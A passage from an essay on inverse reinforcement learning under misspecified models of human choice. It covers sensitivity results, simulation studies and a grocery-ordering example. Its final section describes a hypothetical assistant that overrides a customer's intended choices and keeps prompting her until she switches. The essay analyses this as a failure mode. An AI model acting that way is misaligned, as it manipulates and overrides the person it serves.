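All these methods depend on a choice model that will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the softmax rule can still find the best course of action when people don't follow the rule, as long as they take the best action more often than any other in every situation. The woman who prefers B and usually orders from A doesn't meet this condition. If the method must also rank all the other courses of action correctly, it can tolerate a wrong β but no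 other error. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

These results show whether an inferred reward is wrong, but not by how much. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank every course of action identically. They prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, which means the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

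A tiny error can matter this much when large benefits and losses almost cancel. Suppose each order from A brings the woman a benefit of 90 now and a loss of 100 next week, which again cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who uses 0.89 values the loss at only 89 and thinks A is better by 1. Such large, nearly equal benefits and losses seem unlikely for groceries. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't ruled out. They also suggest combining IRL with other kinds of data and planning for the possibility that the inferred reward is wrong. Both suggestions support asking questions and keeping actions reversible.

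Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They point out that the worst cases arise only when a person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under their log-concavity condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average error in the choice model, where c measures how strongly the condition holds.

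The inattention model doesn't meet this condition. Log-concavity requires each further increase in A's value to add less to the log probability of choosing A. With λ at 0.137, raising the gap in A's favour from −2 to −1 adds 0.023 to the log probability of a repeat order, but raising it from −1 to 0 adds 0.035. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, although the error may still be small in a particular case. Skalse and Abate also object that two reward functions can be close by the squared measure and still rank the options in opposite orders.

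Their evidence from real behaviour comes only from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred where the program was trying to land.

A roughly correct model may be enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming a biased person follows the softmax rule can lead to very poor inferences. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked much better. This suggests that an assistant should include an attention term even with only a rough estimate of λ. But a model with the wrong type of bias can do harm. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, help designed for one kind of learner sometimes left another kind worse off than if it had received no help.

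Learning the bias from data avoids having to choose a type. When Shah and colleagues tried this on simulated people, planning with the inferred rewards earned an average of 86 to 90% of the maximum, compared with 80% when they assumed softmax behaviour and 67% when they assumed optimal behaviour. An exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour earned 98% when the person was optimal, but only 9% when the person followed the softmax rule. The learning method earned almost nothing unless the researchers knew some of the rewards or started by assuming that people were close to optimal. It also used 8,000 demonstrations, which would take the woman more than 150 years to provide at one order a week.

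### Tests on people

Economists have fitted models of attention and switching costs to the choices of Medicare members, and Zheng and colleagues tested the effects of questions on real people. Methods for deciding when to ask have been tested mainly on benchmarks and simulated users, though *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask questions for similar reasons, and that uncertainty matters most to them when a mistake would have serious consequences. Chan and colleagues tested their assistant only with simulated learners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who studied how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning, offer proofs but no experiments.

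A shop could test the combined model by fitting it to customers' ordinary orders and a few interventions, then predicting which replacement service the same customers would choose when theirs closed. If it predicted those choices no better than the softmax rule, the extra terms would not be worth keeping.

### Seeing lag where there is none

A method that allows for lag can override choices that people meant. The 88% probability of preferring B after one active choice of it was calculated from even prior odds. If only 10% of A's regular customers really prefer B, then only 45% of those who pick B once in a forced choice prefer it. The rest prefer A and picked B by mistake or for some passing reason. Moving everyone who picked B once to B would do more harm than good. After two active choices of B, the probability that a customer prefers it rises to 86%, so the assistant should wait for more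 evidence when lag is rare.

Repeated prompts make this worse if the assistant acts on the first answer that favours switching. A woman who prefers A to B by 2.2 says B one time in ten. If the assistant asks her every month and switches her to B as soon as she says B, it has a 65% chance of switching her within ten months. It can avoid this by counting every answer. Nine answers of A and one of B favour a taste for A by thousands to one, if she considered each answer separately.

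The combined model can also explain away almost anything. If λ is close to zero, a lifetime of orders from A is compatible with a strong preference for B. An assistant that also attributed her refusals to inattention could never learn that she likes A. Before it discounts her repeated orders, it should therefore have some other evidence of lag, such as her giving a wrong answer about B's prices. Once she has seen the prices and declined to switch, it should not suggest switching again until something changes.
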